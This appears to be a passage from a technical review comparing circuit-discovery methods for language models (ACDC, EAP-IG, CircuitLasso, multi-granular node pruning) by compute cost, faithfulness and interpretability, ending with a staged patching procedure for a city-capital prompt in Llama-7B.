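| Acronyms | 3,401 | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 7,682 | 108 | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9,782 | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
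| Capital of a country | 5,171 | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 9,599 | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

On eight of the ten behaviours, ACDC found the smallest circuit that reached 0.9, but it took thousands of passes each time. EAP-IG needs no further passes to choose edges once it has scored them. It worked well on narrow tasks such as greater-than, but it needed at least 2,000 edges for the syllogisms and recalling capitals, which are the behaviours closest to the reasoning tasks in earlier sections. In a simple syllogism, for example, the model reads that statement A is true and that B matches A, and has to say whether B is true.

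The policy took about 2,500 passes per behaviour, excluding roughly 600,000 passes of training and about 40,000 more to adapt it to each held-out behaviour before it produced the circuits in the table. With adaptation, it uses more passes on every held-out behaviour than ACDC, which averaged about 8,300. Khadka doesn't claim that the policy reduces total computation. Without adaptation, the policy would use about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC and make up for its training after roughly 100 behaviours, but at least four of the seven held-out circuits fell below 0.9 when adaptation was omitted.

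In the study, 30% to 50% of the edges that the policy kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, so the gradient scores were too low for some edges that the circuits needed.

The policy can't recover edges outside the initial 3,000, which limits where it is useful. Khadka excluded induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges. Larger models would have many more edges to choose from.

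### Sparse regression on recorded activations

ACDC and EAP-IG both use interventions or estimate their effects. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead look for statistical relationships between activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many prompts, records activations at several locations, and predicts each location's activations from those at earlier locations:

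activations at *j* ≈ Σ over earlier locations *i* of *A*(*i*,*j*) × activations at *i*

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients in *A*. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the rest become the edges. The method needs no backward pass or matched counterfactual inputs.

Yin and colleagues calculated when this takes less computation than EAP-IG. Let *L* be the number of locations, *d* the width of each location, *S* the number of transformer blocks, *n* the number of tokens in a prompt, and *f* the width of the MLP's hidden layer divided by *d*. Let ε be how far the fit may remain from the best possible one. After the forward pass that both methods need, the costs per prompt for prompts much shorter than *d* are approximately

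CircuitLasso: *L*(*L* − 1)*d*² / (2√ε)

EAP-IG: 12*Snd*²(2 + *f*)

Setting these equal shows that CircuitLasso is cheaper when

*n* > *L*(*L* − 1) / (24*S*(2 + *f*)√ε)

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and *f* = 4. With one location for each attention layer and each MLP, *L* is 24. For ε = 0.01, CircuitLasso needs less compute than EAP-IG when prompts are longer than about 3 tokens. For ε = 0.0001, the threshold is about 32 tokens. If each of the 144 attention heads is a separate location, *L* rises to 156 and the threshold for ε = 0.01 becomes 140 tokens. CircuitLasso therefore compares best with EAP-IG when prompts are long, locations are few and the tolerance is loose.

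These thresholds are approximate because the formulas leave out constants that depend on the data and count only one forward and one backward pass for EAP-IG. Using five blends, as Hanna and colleagues did, would lower the thresholds to about a fifth of these values.

CircuitLasso's advantage on long prompts comes partly from discarding information about token position. Yin and colleagues averaged each activation over all the tokens in a prompt, so the regression doesn't need more compute as the text gets longer. But the regression then can't distinguish activations at "Dallas" from those at the last token, which seriously limits its use for studying how a model passes an intermediate answer between positions.

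The regression's cost also depends on the number of neurons per location. Yin and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs, and GPT-2 small has 768 of these per location. Using the 3,072 hidden neurons of each MLP instead would multiply the regression's cost by 16 for the same number of locations, while EAP-IG's cost would hardly change. With the 32,768 autoencoder features that Yin and colleagues used in each layer, the regression's cost would be about 1,800 times higher.

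CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG. The CircuitLasso paper describes the method's accuracy as comparable with EAP-IG's, but both methods made many errors. The true circuits in the 16 synthetic tasks had an average of 3.3 edges, of which CircuitLasso missed 1.90 and EAP-IG missed 1.65.

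CircuitLasso was also faster at finding learned features that carried gender information in a task of predicting people's professions from their biographies. In Gemma 2 9B, it took 107 seconds, while SHIFT, a method based on interventions, took 908. These times exclude interpreting the features by hand. The comparison involved features in a single layer, so it doesn't show how fast CircuitLasso would trace a circuit through the whole model.

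A regression can also find an edge where there is no causal connection. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which Yin and colleagues attribute to the two often occurring in the same sentences. They warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects, so a researcher would still need to test the edges by patching.

### Searching components and neurons together

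In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learn masks for attention layers, MLP blocks, heads and neurons in one optimisation, so a researcher doesn't have to choose one size of unit in advance. Each mask mixes a unit's activation on the original prompt with its activation on a corrupted prompt, as in edge pruning. The training objective rewards matching the full model, preferring the right answer and keeping few units. Removing an MLP block also removes all its neurons.

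They measured time and peak memory for four methods on GPT-2 small.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular node pruning | 350 | 6.3 |
| EAP | 21 | 72.8 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17.6 |

Node pruning was about eight times faster than edge pruning and used less than a fifth of the memory, even though it had more masks (55,465, compared with one for each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges). It is more efficient because it only has to carry one original and one corrupted stream through the model. Edge pruning must store all earlier outputs separately, because its masks can give each component a different mixture of them.

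EAP was still far faster than node pruning. It used a lot of memory partly because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Scoring smaller batches and averaging the results would need less memory.

The resulting circuits were smaller than those from edge pruning, but all three matched the full model less closely. The difference was small for the greater-than task.

| Task | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | Divergence | Divergence with edge pruning |
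|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Gendered pronoun | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Greater-than | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Edge pruning removed no MLP blocks or neurons on these tasks, but it wasn't designed to remove individual neurons. Haider and colleagues also didn't time a separate search at each level, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from searching all the levels together.

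The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB processor. On the pronoun task it removed 94.5% of the heads and 80.9% of the MLP neurons, leaving about 56 heads, which a person could examine, and about 88,000 neurons, which are too many. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in the same model, although the task and the ablation were different. Node pruning also doesn't show which of the remaining units affect one another, so a researcher who wants a full circuit still has to find the edges.

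### Costs that pass counts leave out

Checking gradient estimates by patching can take much more computation than producing them. At the speed assumed earlier, estimates for every neuron in Llama-7B take 5.6 seconds for 1,000 short prompts. Patching each of 1,000 shortlisted neurons on each of those prompts takes a million passes, or about 23 minutes. A better ranking can save more time than a faster estimator because it lets the researcher check a shorter list.

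Avoiding counterfactual inputs can also take a lot of computation. IBCircuit, one of the methods in the library by Seth and colleagues, needs only the original prompts but trains its mask for 1,000 epochs by default. If each epoch takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, training requires about as much arithmetic as 3,000 forward passes per prompt, compared with four for EAP. RelP avoids this extra computation by using zero as the second activation, although zero may be an unusual value for some neurons.

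Using pass counts to compare costs also assumes that the processor is fully occupied. Arora and colleagues say their first implementation ran its backward passes one after another, which left much of the processor idle.

Interpreting the units may take the most human time. The neuron descriptions for the Dallas circuit came from an earlier project by Choi and colleagues. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and another model tested how well each candidate predicted the neuron's activations. Describing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B this way would require about 9 million candidates, though other researchers can reuse the results.

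Someone still has to decide what the neurons do together. Scoring the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit took one forward and one backward pass, but examining them would take a person about 21 hours, assuming five minutes each. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their later system, ADAG, automates much of this work, but people must still check its labels.

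### Which unit suits which question

Components are the natural choice for studying how information moves between positions, because only attention can move it. To learn how "Texas" gets from the middle of a prompt to the last token, a researcher needs to find the heads that carry it. Llama-7B has only 1,024 heads, so patching each one is practical for short prompts. Patching also avoids the errors that occur in gradient-based estimates when a head's attention is saturated.

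Neurons are more useful than whole MLP blocks for identifying which fact a model uses. One block may contribute to thousands of facts, so finding that it matters doesn't show whether the model used a fact about Texas or one about California. However, averaging over many prompts can hide neurons that matter for only one fact. Kramár and colleagues observed a few units that mattered only for a particular name, and these would look unimportant in an average over different names. A study of one fact should therefore also report results for individual prompts.

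Researchers can also make small, temporary changes to neurons, such as suppressing the "Texas" group. Kramár and colleagues suggest that changing single units could affect the rest of the computation less than broader interventions, but they didn't test this. For permanent edits, neuron scores can help choose a layer, as in ACE, but ROME and ACE both change a whole MLP matrix. Hase and colleagues' results are a reason to test several layers instead of relying on the location that tracing finds.

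Learned features are worth the effort when the important neurons respond to too many unrelated things and someone has already trained a suitable autoencoder. In the biography task, for example, researchers could recognise features related to gender and remove them.

### A staged search for one prompt

In practice, researchers can combine these methods. They can first follow Kramár and colleagues' recommendation to screen units using gradients, patch the shortlisted ones and run a statistical check. They can then test the selected units together as a circuit.

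Here is one way to do this for a ten-token prompt in Llama-7B. The shortlist sizes are illustrative, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Stage | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Score every head and neuron at all ten positions with gradients | 6 |
| Patch every attention layer and MLP block at each position | 640 |
| Patch the 200 highest-scoring heads and 1,000 highest-scoring neurons | 1,200 |
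| Patch random subsets of the remaining units | 500 |
| Test the circuit | 42 |
| Total | 2,388 |

The first stage takes two forward passes, one backward pass and up to two passes' worth of computation to correct for saturated attention. The second stage patches whole layers because gradient estimates are least reliable for large components. It takes 640 passes, one for each of 64 layers at each of ten positions. The third stage measures the effect of each shortlisted head or neuron at a particular position and replaces the estimate with the result.

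In the last stage, the researcher tests circuits of ten different sizes. Each circuit takes two passes, one with everything outside it ablated and one with the circuit itself ablated, for 20 passes in all. One more pass measures the answer with every unit ablated. The researcher then tests 20 random circuits of the chosen size. If these do nearly as well as the original circuit, the particular units in it matter little. Khadka used this control on the held-out behaviours, and the random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00.

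The 42nd pass tests the intermediate step. The researcher replaces the values of the units that seem to represent Texas with their values from the same question about Chicago. If the model uses these units to represent the bridge entity, its answer should change from "Austin" to "Springfield".

At the assumed speed, the whole procedure takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 82 minutes for patching every neuron at every position. If the model still gives the right answer after the circuit is ablated, it probably has a backup or a second route. The researcher can look for it by repeating the search with the first circuit ablated, which roughly doubles the computation.

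A circuit chosen on one prompt may fit only that prompt. Testing it on 100 new questions about cities and capitals, with their own counterfactuals, would take a few hundred more passes. The researcher would have to match token positions across questions, since city names differ in length.
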